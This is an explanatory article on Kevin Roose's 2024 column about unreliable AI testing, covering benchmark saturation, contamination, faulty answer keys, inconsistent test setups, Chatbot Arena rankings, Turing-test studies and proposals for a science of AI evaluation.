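# Kevin Roose's "A.I. Has a Measurement Problem" and the effort to test AI models reliably

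## What did the column argue, and on what evidence?

In *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem*, a New York Times column published on 15 April 2024, Kevin Roose, who covers technology for the paper, argued that nobody could say reliably how capable or how safe the leading AI models were. He had in mind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Unlike carmakers and drug companies, AI companies did not have to submit their products for testing before selling them, so the public had to rely largely on what the companies claimed. His evidence came from interviews and a large annual report by Stanford University; he reported no tests of his own.

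### How a benchmark works

Most of the complaint concerns benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Roose focused on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, which he likened to the SAT, the American college admission test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

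One of the high-school mathematics questions asks how many numbers the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76; subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which is one too few. The researchers gave the model a prompt that named the subject, showed up to five solved questions as examples, and ended with the new question and the word "Answer". The model then assigned a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the researchers took the most probable letter as its choice. The score is the share of right choices, with no credit for working.

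In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses. By early 2024 Google was advertising a self-reported score of 90% for its Gemini Ultra model.

### The argument

Roose began by saying that friends and colleagues kept asking him which chatbot wrote better Python code, or which image generator made more realistic people, and that he usually shrugged. Most companies published no manuals or detailed release notes, and they updated their models so often that a chatbot could fail at a task one day and manage it the next.

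Roose then briefly raised a second concern, safety. He wrote that without better tests, it is hard to know which abilities are improving faster than expected or which products pose real threats. This is the more serious of his two concerns, but he gave no example of a dangerous ability that testers had missed.

Roose also wrote that each test covers only a small part of what a model can do. HellaSwag, for instance, asks a model to pick the most likely next step in a sequence of events, and TruthfulQA checks whether its answers are truthful. Neither helps someone find out whether a chatbot is good at office work or how strict its safety guardrails are.

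Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU as a graduate student, told Roose that it "probably has another year or two of shelf life". He also said that he had never meant it for bragging rights. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues had thought MMLU likely to prove "an enduring and informative goalpost", even though models had already overtaken people on GLUE, a 2018 language benchmark, within a year, and matched them on its harder successor about a year after its release. Stanford's annual AI Index report shows the same problem across the field. Its *Technical Performance* (2024) lists fifteen benchmarks from the previous edition that its editors dropped. They had noted no improvement since 2022 on twelve of them.

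Several researchers warned Roose that companies administered MMLU in slightly different ways, so their scores might not be comparable. He gave no figures, but in the original MMLU experiments GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the prompt included solved examples and about 37.7% when it did not, a difference of about six points on the same questions. Solved examples are part of the test setup, which is everything around the model during a test, including the prompt, tools and number of attempts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported that changes in prompting could raise one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

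Data contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. MMLU was an obvious candidate for contamination because its questions came from the open web, where companies also gather training text. Roose named the danger but cited no measured case. Outsiders could have measured few cases, because companies often kept their training data private. Liang and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how contaminated their own results were.

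Roose's last criticism was that companies were "essentially grading their own homework". Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told him that most developers judged models by "vibes or instinct". Sam Bowman and Schiefer of Anthropic had described something similar in *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk. Bowman knew of no test that was unsaturated, tracked real usefulness and allowed comparison between companies, which left "a somewhat ad hoc mix of evaluations". In one of Anthropic's internal methods, contractors chatted with a system that gave two replies, perhaps from an old model and a new one, and picked the reply they preferred. This is more systematic than going by instinct, but it still measures preference.

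Roose wanted governments to run programmes that test AI models for raw capability and safety risks, and to fund research into better evaluations. The White House had already directed several federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to work on this. He cited a university test from Stanford that used human judges to rate image generators. He also cited Chatbot Arena, another university project, which is a website where users vote between two anonymous models. He asked companies to commit to working with third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build), to give researchers wider access and to be open about updates. He hoped a publication would review AI products the way Wirecutter, the Times's consumer guide, reviews household goods. He did not say who should pay for audits or what should happen to a model that did badly.

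### What the AI Index counted

The column's strongest evidence came from Nestor Maslej, editor in chief of the AI Index, Stanford's annual report. Maslej told Roose that the lack of standardised evaluation made it "extremely challenging" to compare the limitations and risks of different models. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, a chapter of that year's Index, had recorded which well-known benchmarks five developers reported for one flagship model each. Nine of the benchmarks measured general capability, and five measured what the Index calls responsible AI, which here meant truthfulness, toxic language and social bias.

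| Developer and model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 6 | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Google, Gemini | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral AI, Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 |

In total, the five developers reported 35 of 45 possible capability results and 9 of 25 possible responsible-AI results. No more than three of them used the same responsible-AI benchmark. Reuel names five capability benchmarks, including MMLU, as common to the developers, but Anthropic reported only four results in all, so it cannot have reported all five.

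These counts cover only published scores, and all five developers mentioned further internal tests, so the counts are a poor measure of how much safety testing the developers did. The counts also don't show whether two companies that both reported MMLU ran it in the same way, so they may make the industry's testing look more consistent than it was.

Reuel suggested that the developers might have diverged because older benchmarks had saturated, because new ones kept arriving without reporting standards, or because developers chose the tests that flattered them. Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024), published the same month as the column, asked Maslej about the cause. He replied, "Some of it could be cherry-picking", but also said that nobody knew the reason. Roose's talk of "self-serving hype" goes further than this evidence supports.

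### The reporting that followed

In July 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, went through dozens of benchmark papers and datasets. *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped create a benchmark himself, calling the benchmarks "pretty fundamentally broken". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said they lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

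Bender's objection is more serious than the one about narrow slices, because a test without construct validity may not measure even its own slice well. The reporters' best illustration came from MMLU, which has 1,000 items on "moral scenarios". One item pairs a person who fakes a stomach ache to leave work early with a person who locks the gun safe while their parents sleep. The model must identify whichever act is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Bender said people take a right answer as a sign that the model has learned good values, which she thought was a misreading of the test.

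Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Markup that poor benchmarks survive because everyone wants to compare a new model with the previous ones, which makes a popular test hard to abandon.

The Markup approached Google, Meta and OpenAI, and only Google replied. Its spokesperson, Gareth Evans, defended the company's use of academic and internal benchmarks, saying it used them to measure progress and to let researchers put that progress in context. He added that Google had disclosed in its papers that academic benchmarks were "not foolproof" and could suffer from data leakage, another name for contamination, which was one of the faults Roose listed. Hendrycks declined to answer questions.

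### Outside testing before April 2024

Roose wrote, "There is no independent testing or auditing process for these models." Taken literally, this was wrong, and it fits poorly with the rest of his column. Near the top he wrote that "few independent groups" tested the tools rigorously, and further down he praised Chatbot Arena, which university researchers had started.

The clearest counterexample is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which a Stanford team launched in 2022. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 kinds of task, using the same prompting method for all. They scored accuracy and, where possible, other qualities such as bias and toxicity. Previously, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks; they raised that to 96%. They also published every prompt and response. The project was still running when Roose wrote, and the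 AI Index gives its rankings as of January 2024, with GPT-4 in the lead.

Some outsiders had also tested models for danger. ARC Evals, a group later renamed METR, had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It studied whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) described the group's evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude and came out on 17 March, three days after both models were released. The British government had founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models.

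Roose could have written accurately that no independent testing was compulsory. Outsiders could test only the models they had access to. The first round of HELM lacked Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, two closed models that Liang and colleagues expected to be quite accurate. Testing for dangerous abilities required even closer cooperation with companies. Nicholas Schiefer, who worked on the ARC evaluations from Anthropic's side, told Asterisk that an auditor should not be too cosy with the company, but that the people who best knew how to draw abilities out of Anthropic's models worked at Anthropic.

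### The Turing test

Roose also wrote that current systems could pass the Turing test "with flying colors". The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In its usual modern form, a person chats by text with an unseen partner and then judges whether the partner was a human or a machine.

The studies available in April 2024 did not support his claim. In the largest, Jannai and colleagues' *Human or Not?* (2023), more than 1.5 million people played an online guessing game. Players who were talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time, even though conversations lasted only two minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego allowed five minutes in an experiment first released in October 2023. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT beaten by 1960s computer program in Turing test study*, GPT-4 passed for human in 41% of games. ELIZA, a simple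 rule-based program from the 1960s, did so in 27%, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in 14%. Real people convinced their questioners 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had not passed the Turing test, according to an Ars Technica passage reproduced in Slashdot's *1960s Chatbot ELIZA Beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 In a Recent Turing Test Study*.

GPT-4 did better in results published within weeks of the column. Five days after it, Jones and Bergen (2023) revised *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, adding many more games. GPT-4 now had a success rate of 49.7% with its best prompt, against 66% for humans, and they called the outcome ambiguous. In May, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a randomised experiment with 500 participants in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Questioners took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, against 67%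 for actual humans. The GPT-4 rate was no different from chance, so they counted it as a pass and said no controlled experiment had shown a machine passing before.

So Roose's claim was more premature than wrong, though "flying colors" was an exaggeration even in May. The results also depended heavily on the test setup, which was why he distrusted MMLU scores. In the revised paper, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt, and the best prompt told it to be young, sassy and careless about spelling. A much stronger result, which the two researchers first released about a year after the column, also depended on the prompt. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which each questioner chatted with a person and a model at once and had to pick the human. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time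 when its prompt gave it a character to play, and 36% when it did not.

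## Were the tests as unreliable as the column said, and are newer ones better?

Prompts mattered as much for MMLU as for the Turing test. Google got the 90% score Roose cites for Gemini Ultra by asking the questions in an unusual way. GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra when both were asked in the usual way.

### Comparability

The technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, gives two MMLU scores for each of the two rivals.

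| Test method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts and a consensus rule | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Under the second method, the model wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the attempts agreed, their answer counted. If not, the model gave a single answer without written reasoning. The team had used a separate batch of questions to decide how many attempts had to agree.

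The report discloses all four scores, but its text compares Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a previous record of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score under the five-example method. When both models were tested the same way, Gemini Ultra led by 2.75 points with the consensus rule and trailed by 2.7 without it. The rule added more than six points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than one to GPT-4's. Google's claim to have the first model at human-expert level (89.8%, itself partly a guess) also depended on the rule. Researchers had warned Roose that companies ran MMLU in slightly different ways, and here the difference changed which model scored higher.

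The same thing happened in November 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which frontier models had scored under 1% at its launch in March. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In another post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so Anthropic did better under common rules even though OpenAI had the only perfect score. These results don't show how Claude would do with a setup adapted to it.

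Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the annual report that Roose relied on, still lists non-standard prompting as one reason comparisons between models are unreliable. Its editors nonetheless take some of their scores from company announcements and assume those scores are accurate.

### Saturation

MMLU became outdated about as fast as Hendrycks expected. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the best-known scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

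The scores stopped rising partly because about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. When the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer loses the mark. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score 93.5%. Models can score somewhat higher, because guessing among the four options on the faulty questions would add about 1.6 points, and a model may happen to read an ambiguous question the same way as whoever wrote the key. But a score of 98% would be more worrying than impressive, because the most obvious way for a model to reproduce that many wrong answers is to have seen them before.

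The "year or two" that Hendrycks gave MMLU was about right if he meant how long companies would keep quoting it. Lee wrote in April 2026 that they had stopped reporting MMLU scores within the past year. The estimate was too long if he meant how long the test would separate the best models, because their scores were already bunching when he spoke. Stanford HAI calls MMLU "a widely cited measure", which seems to contradict Lee. But the model scores charted in its MMLU section all come from a different test, MMLU-Pro, which is consistent with Lee's account.

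MMLU-Pro, which appeared in 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten options each, so guessing scores about 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU. For a while it was an improvement. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU and nine apart on MMLU-Pro, and changing the prompt moved scores by about 2%, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU. By early 2026 the top 15 models had all scored 87% or more, with just over four points between first and fifteenth. After about two years, MMLU-Pro was in the same state as MMLU when Roose wrote.

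Hendrycks also co-wrote a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025 and again covers subjects from chemistry to law. The best model at its release, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4%. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%, close to GPT-3's score on MMLU in 2020. MMLU remained useful for roughly four years after that, but few people would expect Humanity's Last Exam to stay useful that long.

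SWE-bench Verified, which has models fix real software problems and runs automatic tests on the result, stopped being useful for different reasons. Stanford HAI's report lists raw scores of about 76% and 77% for leading models released in autumn 2025. It also says performance went from about 60% to "close to 100%" that year, but given the raw scores, those figures are evidently percentages of a human baseline. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Its reasons, according to a September 2026 page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, were that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

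### Faulty questions

Roose did not mention wrong answer keys, which researchers have documented better than most of the faults he listed. One econometrics question in MMLU refers to "question 21", which the model never sees. A computer-security question asks which of four items is not a classic security property. The right answer is "correctness", but the key gives "availability", which is a classic security property. The Markup reported in 2024 that benchmarks often took their material from amateur websites.

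For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question on which at least one model was marked wrong. This method misses faulty questions where every model matched an incorrect answer key, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors were due to faults in the questions or answer keys.

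But some of the remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" refers to. Most of the models tested, which were the leading ones in January 2025, missed the correct answer, "the coffee". Researchers usually retire a benchmark once models score around 90% to 95%, and blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues argue that this lets developers ignore simple mistakes their models still make.

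Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a cheaper method from the people who design exams for humans. They start with a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. If a model's average score is a fair summary of its ability, the answers should follow what exam designers call the Rasch model:

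P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aᵢ* − *dⱼ*))

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so across many models, success on one question should correlate with success on the others. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models lose the mark by giving the true answer, while weaker ones sometimes gain it by making the same mistake as the key. The correlation between that question and the rest then falls, sometimes below zero.

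Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by this kind of correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious in each to human reviewers, including two medical professionals for the medical tests. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Human review is essential because a sound question can look suspicious if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test. The method also needs many different models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

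Stanford HAI mistakenly presented these results as error rates "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K", a set of grade-school maths problems. The axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which is the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers found faulty, not the share of the whole test. The numbers must also be counts rather than percentages. Each of the 50 questions is worth 2%, so an odd percentage is impossible, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Forty-two faulty questions out of 50 is 84%, exactly the maximum that Truong and colleagues report.

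GSM8K's real error rate is far below 42%, though the published figures differ. Vendrow and colleagues put it at 5% in their text, but their table lists 27 bad or mislabelled questions in a sample of 300, which is 9%. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work of Truong and colleagues also gives a rate "as high as 5%", but its count, 88 of 997 questions, is nearly 9%. The counts are better evidence than the rounded figure, so 9% is probably more accurate.

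Automatic grading adds more errors. Truong and colleagues took their GSM8K answers from HELM, the independent Stanford project, whose grading program marked "$7" as right and "$7.00" as wrong. About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because of faults like this one, so independent testers can be careless too. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top.

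The best evidence suggests that new questions written by experts have these problems too. FrontierMath consists of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. On 12 June 2026, its publisher released a second version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12, leaving 338 problems. Harder questions may be harder to check because fewer people can tell when the answer is wrong.

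Epoch AI at least published the correction. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the Stanford method, said in Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) that benchmark developers had a "mixed" reaction to his team's work. Most agreed that better measurement was necessary, but they were often reluctant to commit to maintaining their tests.

### Contamination

Roose could have found something close to a measured case of contamination in Google's technical report. The Gemini Team trained its models for an extra hundred steps on web pages that corresponded to the training questions of HellaSwag, the benchmark about the next step in a sequence of events. With one example in the prompt, Gemini Ultra then scored 96.0% on HellaSwag's separate validation questions, against 92.3% for GPT-4. With ten examples and no extra training, Gemini Ultra's official score is 87.8%, against a published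 95.3% for GPT-4. A little extra training on related text, without the test answers, was apparently enough to move Gemini Ultra from well behind GPT-4 to ahead of it.

The obvious way to check whether models have memorised a test is to give them a new one just like it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for GSM8K in 2024. Its annotators, who included schoolteachers, spent three weeks writing new problems for a set called GSM1k. According to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, the problems went through three rounds of checking, which included having a second person solve each one. The two sets matched in how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. A model that had learned to do the arithmetic should therefore score about the same on both.

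*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on new problems than on GSM8K, and that several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to have larger drops. The two were only loosely related (r² = 0.36), but this suggests partial memorisation. Many models, especially frontier models, showed little sign of it. Roose's main examples were frontier models, so the results on this test give little support to the charge that contamination let them cheat.

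Later experiments changed the wording of existing problems. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models on reworded competition maths problems. Smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held comparatively steady. The experiment can't show whether a model failed a reworded problem because it had memorised the original or because it misunderstood the new wording.

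The same doubt applies to a better-known result from Apple. Its researchers added irrelevant details to problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and gave separate results for the questions whose added details were truly irrelevant. Some of the added details were evidently relevant, so flawed questions may have caused some of the errors that people blamed on the models.

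None of this shows that frontier models in general haven't memorised test questions. School arithmetic is easy for them, so they have little to gain from memorising it, and OpenAI complained about SWE-bench Verified partly because models had seen the problems. One defence is to keep the questions private, as Epoch AI does with all but twelve of the FrontierMath problems. But then outsiders can't check the problems for errors, and they have to trust whoever holds the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

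### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Roose praised, is now called simply Arena. It has no answer key to leak or get wrong. Instead it turns users' votes into ratings modelled on Elo, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400))

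The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes. In early 2023 OpenAI's top model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, which by this formula means that users would prefer OpenAI's about 76% of the time. The leaders' scores have since moved closer together, even though the ratings have no maximum. In March 2026 Stanford HAI found Anthropic first with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means it would win about 53% of votes between the two.

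Votes also measure what people like, which may not be correct. Voters can favour longer replies, a certain style or whichever reply comes first. *How Do You Measure AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, includes the complaint that a model can write a sales email that looks right, but nobody knows whether it would get the desired response.

The more damaging criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh and colleagues argued that companies using the site could test or swap versions of a model outside the public record, which biases the ranking. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions, and luck in the votes typically shifts each rating by 8 points. The highest-rated version will be overrated by about 12 points on average. If the company publishes only that version, it gains more than the gap between Anthropic and xAI without improving the model, at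 least until new votes correct the rating.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to data from the site, and that training on more Arena-style conversations raised a model's results on tests derived from Arena. This resembles contamination, except that the model has been trained on the preferences of the people who judge it rather than on the test questions.

Meta faced both kinds of accusation in 2025 over its Llama 4 model. Critics said the company had used specialised versions to climb the leaderboard and might have trained on benchmark test data. Meta disputed the claims, and Stanford HAI reports both sides without judging who is right. It is hard for outsiders to prove that a company trained on test data without seeing the training data. Specialised versions should be easier to police, because a leaderboard can require the version people vote on to be the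 one the company releases.

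## What would a science of evaluation look like?

Some AI researchers treated Roose's complaint as a research problem. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quoted his phrase "a tangle of sloppy tests" in their abstract and argued that social scientists had faced the same difficulty. "Reasoning" and "safety" are much the same kind of concept as democracy and ideology, which social scientists have been measuring for over fifty years even though nobody can observe either directly and scholars disagree about what the words mean.

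### Defining what a test measures

Wallach and colleagues adapted a framework from political science that separates four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, including what an observer would expect to see. The *measurement instrument* is what produces the numbers, such as the questions and the scoring rule. The *measurements* are the numbers.

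The background concept of mathematical reasoning, for example, includes solving contest problems, following a proof, noticing a wrong step and perhaps contributing to research. A researcher could narrow this to solving unfamiliar school-level problems by valid steps. They would then name the signs to look for, such as a correct answer and sound working, and decide how much each should count. They would collect problems, write a prompt and choose graders only after making these decisions, and the last step would produce a score, such as 90%.

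Benchmark makers usually rush the definition, and often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues say that mathematical reasoning is usually defined, but incompletely. Suppose one model gets 90 answers out of 100 right, 60 of them with sound working, and another gets 85 right, 84 of them with sound working. The first model ranks higher if graders check only the answers, but the second does if they also require sound working. Either set of results could be published as scores for "mathematical reasoning".

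The paper also answers objections the researchers had heard in conversation. Some colleagues said that current tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. The researchers reply that this is no longer good enough when people rely on AI in so many real settings. Others said they already checked their scores against labelled data, but this covers only one narrow kind of validity. Developers without the time or money to consult social scientists can still use the framework, though consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. The researchers agree with the complaint that adopting the framework would take a lot of work.

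The first objection is stronger than it appears from the reply. A test based on a poor definition may still rank models roughly correctly, which is enough for many buyers.

### Lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft

Roose contrasted AI companies with carmakers and drug companies. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which cites his 2024 reporting, examines how testing matured in such industries.

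One lesson was to measure what happens in real use. Drugs go through staged trials, but doctors and patients also report side effects once a drug is on sale. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI testers had done little of this. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

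Another was to keep revising the measure. The car industry first blamed drivers for accidents, then asked how well a car protected the people inside it. European rules later covered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too.

The last lesson was that good testing needs institutions with money and authority. A 1938 law let the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Weidinger and colleagues credit the law with creating the agency, which already existed, but the new power is closer to what Roose wanted for AI. Testing AI is also expensive. The first round of HELM, Stanford's independent project, cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models alone.

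The main weakness of the comparison with drugs is that chatbots have no stated purpose. A trial can check whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but a product that people use for tax questions, poetry and company has no equivalent outcome to measure. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different days.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

The largest check on construct validity is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small OpenAI model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how the researchers had defined what they wanted to measure, picked their questions, scored the answers and justified their claims.

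Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, leaving about 41% of papers with a definition that most researchers would accept. A researcher can define "harmlessness" precisely and others may still dispute the definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

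These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that appear in product launches.

GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, has faulty answer keys, but Bean and colleagues considered it a generally valid test of school maths. They were less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

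In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If benchmarks are valid, those that test the same ability should rank models similarly, and those that test different abilities should agree less.

Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, because tests sharing a label such as "refusal" or "bias" frequently produced only weakly related rankings. Capability benchmarks failed the second, because knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as they agreed with each other. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared subject did.

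BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can happen. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

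Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several behaviours that have no reason to go together. Model size could explain their result for knowledge and reasoning, a possibility they did not rule out. The 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and bigger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, height and reading ability rise together among children aged 6 to 16 because both increase with age, even though they are different things.

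So the colleagues who said that current tests "kind of work" were partly right. Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, even if their labels mean little, but this defence doesn't work for safety tests.

### What error bars can and can't show

Even a valid test gives a slightly different score with a different selection of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is:

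standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

MMLU has 14,042 scored questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/14,042), or about 0.25 percentage points. The AIME, an American maths competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year, so the standard error at the same accuracy is about 5.5 points. Two models that score 87% and 93% on one year's questions may well be equally good.

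The formula accounts only for luck in the selection of questions. It doesn't account for a favourable test setup or for MMLU's faulty questions, whose share of the test is 26 times the standard error. Two testing methods ranked GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in opposite orders on MMLU, each by a gap of more than six standard errors. Luck therefore explains neither result, and a buyer can't use statistics to decide which method to trust.

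When one AI model grades another's answers, adding questions doesn't correct the judge's bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates error due to the questions from error due to the judge. If a judge favors one model's style, it will probably do so on every question, so asking more questions only makes the biased result look more precise. On three of the four benchmarks studied, two judges with 30 questions were more reliable than one judge with any number of questions.

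### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Saturation creates a different problem. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the old tests are too easy for one and the new tests too hard for the other. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method is close to the Rasch model that exam designers use to find faulty questions, except that whole benchmarks take the place of single questions:

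expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*(*c* − *d*))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose *s* is 1 throughout. An old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on a medium benchmark, one unit below, so the medium benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. A new model then scores 73% on the medium benchmark. It must be two units more capable than the old model, and it should score about 95% on the easy benchmark, even though it was never tested on it. With enough overlapping results, Epoch can compare models released years apart. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025,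 has 150.

A single score works as a summary because capability benchmarks tend to agree, as Desai and colleagues found, but it hides where they differ. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on maths benchmarks but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so someone choosing a model to write code by its overall score would have picked the weaker one.

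Small gaps on the index also deserve little weight. The 23 October issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists Fable 5.1 at 166 points instead of 164, presumably because Epoch recalculates the scale as results come in. That two-point change is as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead had been. The index also depends on the quality of the scores behind it, so if companies train their models for popular benchmarks, the ratings go up too.

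### Time horizons

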